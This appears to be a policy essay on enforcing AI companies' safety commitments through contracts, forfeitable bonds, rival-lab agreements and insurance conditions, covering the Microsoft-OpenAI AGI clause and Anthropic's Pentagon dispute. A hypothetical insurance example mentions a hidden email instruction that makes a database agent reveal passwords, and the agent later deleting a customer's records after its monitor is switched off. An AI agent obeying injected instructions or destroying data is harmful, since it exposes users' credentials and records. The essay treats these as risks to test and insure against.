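English and American courts generally enforce a promise only if somebody accepted it and gave something in exchange. A company typically makes a safety pledge to the public at large, so no particular person has accepted it or given the company anything for it. Even an engineer who joined the company partly because of the pledge did not bargain for it. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if somebody reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice, but a member of the public would struggle to show what she did differently because a company promised to test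 its models.

A public announcement can become a contract. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1892, a firm had advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Mrs Carlill used the ball, caught influenza and won her £100. The judges held that she had accepted the offer by using the ball, and they took the deposit as evidence that the firm meant the offer seriously. An AI company could similarly offer $1 million to the first person who shows that it released a model without the outside assessment it had promised.

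It is simpler to add the promise to an agreement the developer is signing anyway. A bank buying access to a model could require the developer, in exchange for payment, to follow its own safety framework. The bank should attach a dated copy of the framework so that the developer can't change its duty by posting a new version.

### Choosing the other party

| Counterparty | What it gives in exchange | What it can do after a breach | Why it may do nothing |
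|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Payment | Stop buying or claim money | It wants the new model early |
| Cloud supplier | Computing power | Suspend service | It would lose revenue |
| Investor | Capital | Withhold the next instalment | It profits from a fast release |
| Evaluator | Expertise and credibility | Publish, resign or sue for access | It needs the company's fees or goodwill |
| Government | Purchases or permits | Cancel, sue or buy elsewhere | It may want the restriction lifted |
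| Rival laboratory | A matching promise | Drop its own restraint or sue | Competition law may void the agreement |

The parties with the most power over a developer usually gain when it releases models quickly. Microsoft has been both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it. Under the October 2025 terms, it held a 27 percent stake worth about $135 billion, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services. If Microsoft cut off OpenAI's computing power over a safety breach, it would damage its own investment.

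An evaluator can have a similar conflict. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. A firm with that much money at stake would hesitate to sue Anthropic.

A better promisee may be a trustee created for the purpose, with no stake in the release, its own budget for lawyers and a duty to enforce the promise. The trustee would have little to offer in exchange, but under English law a company can bind itself without an exchange by signing a deed.

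### Rights for people outside the contract

Most of the people a safety promise protects are not parties to the contract. An outsider who benefits from a term usually cannot enforce it unless the parties grant that right, so the contract has to specify who may sue. A company is unlikely to give the right to everyone its model might harm, because it could then face millions of claimants. It might accept a single trustee who acts for them.

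The parties also have to give up their power to remove the clause. Under the general American rule, they can change or cancel an outsider's right until the outsider has agreed to it, sued on it or relied on it. A drafter can prevent this by having the trustee sign at the outset and barring amendments to the clause without the trustee's written consent.

### Remedies

The ordinary remedy for breach is damages, a payment that puts the wronged party where it would have been if the other had kept its promise. Suppose Example AI releases a model without the promised assessment and nothing goes wrong. The customer has lost nothing, so a court would award a token sum at most. If the release carried a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm, the company imposed an expected loss of $200 million on other people, and 99 times out of 100 it would pay little or nothing. If the harm did occur,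 most victims would not be parties to the contract, the loss might exceed the company's assets, and the contract would probably cap its liability.

The parties can instead agree in advance on a sum payable on breach, so the customer doesn't have to prove a loss. American courts treat the sum as a penalty, and refuse to enforce it, if it is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest in performance, which leaves more room for a promise about safety. Under either rule, the contract should record why the customer cares about the assessment and how the parties arrived at the figure.

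A court order suits a promise to hold back a model, because a judge can easily tell whether the company has obeyed. Judges usually grant such orders only where money would be an inadequate remedy, and the difficulty of pricing a safety risk helps to show that it would be. The order has to come before the release, especially if the company plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A clause requiring 14 days' notice of any release would give the promisee time to ask a court for the order.

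A customer can terminate a contract without going to court, but then loses the model too. The threat to terminate works best for a large buyer with another supplier ready. With escrow, a neutral third party holds money from the start and pays it out under fixed instructions, so the promisee does not have to collect from a company that is fighting the claim or has run out of cash.

### How large a bond has to be

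A forfeitable bond is a deposit that the company gets back if it keeps its promise and loses if somebody proves a breach. In the notation used earlier, breaking the promise costs p × S + R, where S is now the size of the bond. The company has no reason to break its promise if this is at least K, the cost of keeping it, which means that

S ≥ (K − R) / p

In the earlier example, delay cost $400 million, the reputational loss from a breach was $50 million and the chance of proving the breach was 60 percent. The bond would have to be at least (400 − 50) / 0.6, or about $583 million.

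This assumes that an honest company always gets its money back. If there is a chance f that it loses the bond by mistake, keeping the promise costs K + f × S, and the condition becomes

S ≥ (K − R) / (p − f)

With a 5 percent chance of such a mistake, the minimum bond rises to $350 million / 0.55, or about $636 million. It would be $1.4 billion if the chance of proof were only 30 percent, and about $412 million if better monitoring raised that chance to 90 percent. Paying for a better verifier may therefore be cheaper than posting a larger bond. Locking up $636 million costs the company about $38 million a year if the money earns 4 percent and the company's capital costs 10 percent.

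The bond also has to stay in place if the company withdraws its promise. If the company can cancel its pledge and collect the deposit, D is still the $20 million of bad press from the original example. The escrow agent should hold the money until a fixed date, whatever happens to the pledge. Any forfeited money should go to somebody who cannot waive the breach, such as a medical charity. A customer who stood to receive it would have a motive to allege breaches, and might also accept payment to waive a real one.

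The rule against penalties is a serious obstacle because American courts also apply it to bonds and can limit the forfeit to the loss the breach caused. A company that forfeited $636 million over a breach that harmed no one could ask for most of it back. English law may be more permissive, but a statute requiring the bond would be safer than relying on either country's contract law.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

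OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once had a term that depended on a capability threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached AGI. According to AI Productivity's description of the original deal, Microsoft's commercial licence would then become void and OpenAI would no longer have to share the technology. OpenAI presented the exclusion of AGI from the licence as part of a structure meant to serve humanity, so people outside the two companies had reason to care about it.

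The trigger was vague, and each company had a financial interest in how the board read it. OpenAI could escape its obligations by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit if the declaration never came. The programmer Simon Willison, who has traced how the clause's wording changed, quotes a report that documents OpenAI gave to investors tied AGI to the ability to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. A profit threshold is easier to measure, but it has little to do with whether a system is dangerous.

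In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until the panel did so, and before a declaration Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to develop AGI only within limits on computing power, according to OpenAI. The panel made verification more credible, but the same revision removed much of a declaration's effect by extending Microsoft's licence through 2032 and including models built after AGI.

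OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the rest of the clause in April 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, whether or not anyone builds AGI (Microsoft, 2026). According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and these payments no longer depend on technical progress. Willison found that only two months earlier, the companies had described the clause as unchanged.

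The companies had a sound commercial reason to remove the provision. A dispute over one word could have disrupted enormous investments, and both companies said they wanted more certainty. Neither broke the contract, since two parties can ordinarily rewrite their own agreement. Outsiders had no contractual right to object, and the litigation over OpenAI's founding purpose concerns other duties.

The requirement for the other party's consent kept D high only while that party wanted the promise kept. Microsoft had strong reason to want this promise removed, so OpenAI did not have to offer anything for its consent. A drafter who wants such a term to last has to give a veto to someone who would lose from its removal.

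### Anthropic and the defence department

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, arose because the department, a customer, wanted to remove restrictions on its own conduct. Most of the facts are undisputed and appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the usage policy for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, but that autumn it demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

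These restrictions were purely contractual and had no working verifier. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude, so the department could probably have broken them without Anthropic finding out. The department still fought over the wording, which suggests that it expected its own staff to follow the contract, or that it objected on principle to a supplier setting limits.

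On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the department's partners, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

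The government argues that commanders answerable to elected leaders should decide how to use a lawful tool. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, describes an argument about whether Claude could help stop incoming missiles. People familiar with the administration said Amodei had told officials to check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every draft it proposed had allowed missile defence. Whichever account is right, a military buyer has reason to worry about an emergency that the contract's drafters did not foresee.

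Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Its lawyer later told the appeals court that the department could simply decline to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

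The department had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and misapplied the first statute. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

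The federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the designation under the second statute, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks that the department considered authorised. The statute concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply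 chain risk*.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the second designation stands. The department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from buying it. The department had planned to move all its classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

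Anthropic estimates that keeping its two restrictions cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. That figure does not count any consumers it gained by refusing to drop them. The contract did not force Anthropic to keep the restrictions, because the only other party wanted them removed and would have released it at once. One supplier's refusal also cannot prevent the uses it objects to. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and an official told Albergotti that xAI was already on board.

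### Agreements among rival laboratories

A company loses less by holding back if its competitors accept the same limits. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026, leaders of AI companies increasingly agreed that development might have to slow, but none could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development.

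Suppose that $300 million of Example AI's $400 million cost of delay is business lost to rivals, and the rest is revenue that arrives late. If the rivals wait too, the $300 million loss disappears. But each company is then tempted to release while the others wait and take their customers. Assume that evaluators detect a breach within weeks and that the agreement then frees the others to release, so this head start is worth only $60 million. K is then $160 million, and the bond needed to deter a breach falls from $636 million to $200 million.

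American competition law may forbid the agreement. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts assess many agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. They treat others, including most agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. According to Lawfare, a coordinated pause would be illegal per se if a court considered it a restriction on output. A safety motive may not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

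An illegal agreement is also a poor commitment device, since courts will not enforce it and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. The antitrust risk depends on the agreement's design. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, discussed in Lawfare, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until the problem is understood and safety thresholds are met. The companies could do this voluntarily, by agreement, through a shared auditor or under a law that requires it. The risk varies with how much commitment the scheme demands, so a stricter agreement may be more effective but harder to defend.

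Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that in September 2026 Amodei asked for a waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's earlier call for regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had by then been discussing safety for weeks and were working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because agreeing on how to test a model restricts competition much less than agreeing on when to release it.

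Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, under the Sherman Act, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because announcing similar plans is not illegal by itself.

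Opponents of an antitrust waiver suspect that it would enable a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also fear that it would strengthen the largest developers, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes Amodei's promise to admit evaluators, which is credible because it burdens Anthropic, from the proposed joint limits, which would also restrain its competitors. The cartel objection applies more strongly to the joint limits. A waiver could reduce the risk of collusion by covering only published safety conditions, expiring on a fixed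 date and excluding any discussion of prices or customers.

Existing law offers less protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only a partial safe harbour, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Lawfare proposes that officials issue guidance committing them to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, but this would not stop private lawsuits.

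Without a waiver, each company could sign its own contract with an evaluator or a government and include a term that suspends its duty if a rival releases a comparable model. The companies would have to decide separately, because if each signed only after hearing that the others would, a plaintiff could argue that the contracts were really one agreement.

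## Making insurance depend on safety measures

An insurer loses money when a model it covers causes harm, whereas most other parties that contract with a developer gain when it releases models quickly. The insurer therefore has a reason to ask about safeguards before it signs a policy, and to refuse payment if they were missing. An insurance condition is a term that makes cover or its price depend on the developer taking stated measures, which the insurer then verifies and enforces.

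A lack of insurance can also stop an activity altogether. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) gives the example of Iranian oil in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. In 2012, sanctions by the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

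### How an insurer influences a company

Before offering cover, an insurer can inspect a company and turn it down. It can write conditions into the policy, exclude some kinds of loss and cap what it will pay. It can charge less to a company with better safeguards, and require the company to pay the first part of every loss. After an accident, it can investigate and refuse the claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that insurers sometimes research safer technology or lobby for stricter rules. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance, but AIUC did not fund the article.

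Insurance also weakens a company's motive to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a safeguard costs $15 million a year and lowers the chance of a $1 billion claim by two percentage points, which saves $20 million on average. An uninsured company would buy it, but a company with full cover at a fixed premium would not, because the insurer would keep the saving. The insurer can correct this by taking $17 million off the premium of any company that installs the safeguard, which leaves both better off. But the insurer has to be able to check that the safeguard is in place, or it will give the discount to every company that claims to have it.

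### One policy year

Suppose Example AI applies in October for $50 million of cover for an AI agent that maintains customers' databases. The insurer asks on the application form whether a separate monitor can stop the agent before it deletes data, and the head of security answers yes. The insurer's testers attack the agent for two weeks and find that a hidden instruction in an email can make it reveal passwords. The insurer demands a fix before it will offer terms.

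In December the insurer offers a policy for $1.5 million. Example AI must pay the first $2 million of any loss, and the policy excludes copyright claims. One condition requires the monitor to run whenever the agent can change a customer's data. A buyer has to read such details closely because, as the law firm Fenwick observes, insurers may narrow cover through definitions and application questions without adding an obvious exclusion.

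Cover begins on 1 January. In May, engineers switch the monitor off for one large customer because it slows the agent down, and nobody tells the insurer. In August the agent deletes that customer's records, and the customer demands $30 million. When Example AI claims on its policy, the insurer asks for the monitoring logs and finds the gap.

The insurer can refuse this claim because Example AI broke a condition, but the rest of the policy stays in force. If the monitor had never existed, the insurer could rescind the policy, which means returning the premium and treating the cover as if it had never begun. Every other claim from that year would fail too. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind a cyber policy because the customer, a manufacturer hit by ransomware, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed.

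Example AI can dispute the refusal. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer generally cannot refuse a claim because a safeguard was missing if the policyholder shows that its absence could not have made the loss more likely. Example AI would lose that argument over deleted records, but might win it if the agent had libelled somebody instead. American courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, as Trout notes, so a condition requiring "appropriate monitoring" would be hard to enforce. Exclusions can fail in the same way. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which the insurers called an act of war. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and they settled in January 2024.

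Refusing the claim punishes Example AI, but the customer may go unpaid if Example AI cannot afford $30 million. A better clause would have the insurer pay the customer and then recover the money from Example AI, as some compulsory motor insurance does. The insurer also learned about the missing monitor three months late, and only because of an accident. If the policy had required Example AI to send the logs every week, the insurer could have threatened to cancel the policy in May.

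### Cover for businesses that use AI

Most businesses that use AI still rely on older policies that neither include nor exclude it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way. An insurer that has not noticed a risk sets no conditions and charges nothing for it, so silent cover creates moral hazard without any inspection to limit it.

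Insurers have started to remove coverage for generative AI from general liability policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, made exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert*. Of two narrower forms, one applies only to personal and advertising injury and the other to products and completed work. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar exclusions will spread to policies that protect directors and professionals.

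CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state commissioners approved more than 80 percent of such requests. Many of these insurers have only secured the option to withdraw cover. AIG adopts the standard forms automatically and has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording is the broadest and would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because somebody suing it mentioned AI. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned insurers that it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if their insurer imposed AI exclusions.

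A smaller group of insurers covers AI explicitly. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays up to $50 million when a model's performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers invented answers and poor performance up to $25 million, and CFC added AI wording to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that insurers specialise, with some concentrating on unreliable models and others on deepfakes or autonomous machines. The study used insurers' public statements rather than their contracts, so the policies may cover less than insurers advertise.

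AIUC ties its insurance cover to AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including an Anthropic co-founder. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in areas such as security and reliability. Accredited auditors examine a company's procedures once a year, a service BSI offers through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. A certified company can buy cover of up to $50 million. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced the first policy backed by the standard.

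Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, examines the weaknesses of this arrangement in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The company seeking a certificate decides which agent to submit and chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents failed. Even a strict test of one agent is little evidence of whether a frontier developer will hold back a dangerous model.

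### Cover for frontier developers

The leading developers have far less insurance than they might need. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and is paying it from its own funds, according to CSIS. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Developers shift part of the risk to customers instead. OpenAI's standard terms generally cap its liability to a business at what that business paid in the previous twelve months.

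Even a small policy can lead to an outside assessment, because specialty insurers often test a model before they price the policy. However, none of these reports describes a safety condition in a leading developer's policy, and it is unclear whether an insurer could delay a release.

Insurance that protects executives from personal liability may influence them more. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, suggested it could give the September accord some force. If a company's internal team records a safety problem, an insurer might in some circumstances use the record to deny the executives cover. Executives would then have a personal reason to fix problems, but also a reason to want them left unrecorded. An insurer could avoid this by protecting executives who disclose a problem promptly and denying cover only to those who conceal it.

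### A premium discount against a delay

At current policy limits, savings on insurance are unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to wait. In the earlier example, keeping a promise to wait for an outside assessment cost Example AI $400 million, and breaking it cost $50 million in lost reputation. Suppose an insurance condition replaces the contract penalty. Trout assumes that American property and liability premiums average 2 to 3 percent of cover. At 3 percent, a $300 million policy costs $9 million a year. A generous 20 percent discount for waiting would save $1.8 million, less than half a percent of the $400 million cost of waiting.

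Losing the cover would cost more. Assume that a model released without the assessment has a 10 percent chance of causing a claim that uses up the whole policy, and that the insurer then has a 60 percent chance of successfully refusing to pay. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.6 × $300 million, or $18 million. The table shows the total of these costs for three policy sizes.

| Cover | Discount lost | Expected loss from refused claims | Reputational loss | Cost of breaking the promise | Cheaper course |
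|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $1.8 million | $18 million | $50 million | $70 million | Release |
| $3 billion | $18 million | $180 million | $50 million | $248 million | Release |
| $20 billion | $120 million | $1.2 billion | $50 million | $1.37 billion | Wait |

Waiting is cheaper than breaking the promise only with the largest policy, $20 billion, which is Trout's estimate of the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. This result also assumes a 10 percent chance of an enormous claim. At 1 percent, breaking the promise would cost only $290 million, and Example AI would release the model. The premium for $20 billion of cover would be $600 million a year before the discount, so a company free to choose would probably buy less.

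A small policy can bind a developer if customers insist on it, as the oil ports did. Suppose customers who bring in $700 million of profit may leave if Example AI loses its insurance, and the insurer has a 60 percent chance of discovering the breach and cancelling. The expected loss is $420 million, which makes waiting cheaper even without counting damage to its reputation. This works only if Example AI can't find another insurer that asks fewer questions. Otherwise the cost of withdrawing from the promise, D in the earlier notation, is little more than the trouble of changing insurers.

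### Self-insurance and losses larger than the company

A developer can avoid using an outside insurer. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive helps the parent set money aside, but its managers would have to police the company they answer to. According to Trout's 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a $20 billion claim themselves, so they have little need for insurance with conditions they dislike.

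Smaller developers have the opposite problem. A company with $5 billion of assets can lose at most $5 billion, however much harm it causes, so it has too little reason to prevent a $20 billion accident. An insurer liable for the rest has more reason to prevent it, but only up to the policy limit. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, AIUC puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, five times what Trout thinks one company could insure. Existing policies also almost always exclude war-like acts and critical infrastructure failures, both ways an AI catastrophe might happen.

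### Do insurers make companies safer?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compare insurers to regulators, because insurers assess the harm an activity can do and decide which safety measures are worthwhile. Insurers also resemble courts when they verify claims and work out who caused a loss. Building on this comparison, Trout's 2025 article argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. This is most likely where companies were already taking too little care.

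Trout thinks frontier AI meets that description. Developers are racing for a huge market, and each pays the full cost of its safety research while competitors copy much of the benefit. One company's accident could also turn the public against all of them. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) compares this with fire insurance. Fireproofing one house also protects the neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains from all of that protection. AIUC's founders make a similar case for combining standards, audits and insurance in *Underwriting Superintelligence*. In the opinion piece *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist add that smaller AI companies already need insurance to win business customers. All of these writers have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

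Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers reliably make policyholders safer. They describe insurers that cut prices to win customers, failed to control moral hazard, and encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. In 2025, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff similarly found that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. These insurers may also have financed criminals by routinely reimbursing ransom payments. Trout concedes that some cyber insurers sent lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings might prove negligence. But he argues that cyber insurers have improved, since they now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requirements such as multi-factor authentication.

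The statistics that advocates cite do not settle the dispute. Trout credits better technology and safety practices with halving American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers liable and insurers sent inspectors. But there was no comparison group, and the Depression and World War II also transformed factories in those years.

Two studies with stronger designs reached different results. Cohen and Dehejia, in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), studied every American state from 1970 to 1998, a period when many made car insurance compulsory. They used these changes in law to separate the effect of insurance from other causes, and found that wider insurance led to more deaths. Yin, Kunreuther and White, in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), used 14 years of records on leaks from underground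 fuel tanks, and found that leaks fell by more than 20 percent when a state replaced its public clean-up fund with private insurance.

The findings are compatible. The drivers became less careful when they went from no insurance to some, whereas the tank owners already had cover from a public fund that ignored their precautions and moved to private policies priced according to them. Cover tied to precautions therefore seems to work better than cover that isn't, but the fuel-tank study does not show that having insurance is safer than having none. A fuel tank is also far easier to inspect than a frontier model.

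Pricing may also be difficult because insurers have few past losses to learn from. Recorded losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for false advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Trout replies that every new risk lacks a record, and that insurers can test AI models cheaply, which they could never do with reactor accidents. But a test of this year's model may reveal little about next year's. Even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage some reckless expansion, although it would not reward the company for adding a safeguard.

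### The nuclear comparison

The American nuclear industry combines compulsory insurance with inspection by other operators. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not take on the whole risk of commercial reactors. Operators must now carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, operators across the country pay a retrospective premium, charged only after the accident, of up to about $158 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. Congress would decide how to pay for anything beyond that.

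A utility with four reactors could therefore owe $632 million for an accident at somebody else's plant, so it has a direct interest in how other utilities behave. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer (owned by its policyholders), requires utilities to belong to the institute and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Its policies cover damage to the plants, so a poor grade raises the price of that cover but not the price of the public liability insurance that the Act requires.

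Serious incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, according to Trout, who gives insurers part of the credit. The federal regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so nobody can tell from the trend how much the insurers contributed. The evidence that insurers understood the risk is stronger. In the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated once in every 20,000. The insurers' estimate proved roughly right.

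Frontier AI has no such compulsory cover, and no developer has to pay for another's accident. American developers don't need an operating licence that a regulator could withdraw if their insurance lapsed. A pool might be easy to organise because there are so few developers, but each would owe a much larger share. Six companies sharing a $15 billion layer, for example, would owe $2.5 billion each.

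Peer inspection would be harder to copy in AI. Most utilities served separate regions when they founded their institute and lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and would reveal trade secrets to rivals, so they would need independent inspectors such as METR. The losses would also differ, because a reactor accident happens at one site, whereas a fault in a popular model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

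### Making insurance compulsory

Several proposals would have governments require AI developers to carry insurance that they won't buy voluntarily or can't find on the market. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance, modeled on the nuclear industry's. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes combining compulsory insurance with a new liability rule for events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it had been careless, but only up to a fixed amount. Insurers would then have more reason to prevent accidents, since they would gain less from hiring lawyers to shift the blame.

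Safety conditions in an insurance policy would be much harder to escape if insurance were compulsory. At present, a developer can let its policy lapse and keep operating. If it needed insurance to operate, a developer that no longer accepted the conditions would have to find another insurer or close. For this to work, the government would have to set minimum safety conditions, because if it required only a certain amount of cover, developers would look for the insurer with the weakest conditions.

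The design Trout favours in 2025 would cover only catastrophes, ban captive insurers that insure just their parent company, and encourage developers to form a mutual. Because the members would pay for one another's accidents, each would want the others to meet strict conditions. The federal McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules, although it does not protect boycotts. This exemption might let rival developers set safety conditions through a mutual without the waiver Amodei requested, but a court could still decide that an agreement to delay releases was unrelated to insurance.

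If insurers refused to supply cover, a mandate would amount to a ban, unless the government created a pool and made them join it. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a summary of a July 2026 report led by AIUC, says coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on things like incident data and standards. According to CSIS, the full report outlines about $500 million of private cover beneath an industry fund in the low tens of billions. CSIS would add a federal backstop above both, but only after better loss data exists. That order is sensible because a government that pays too early relieves developers and insurers of the losses they are supposed to prevent.

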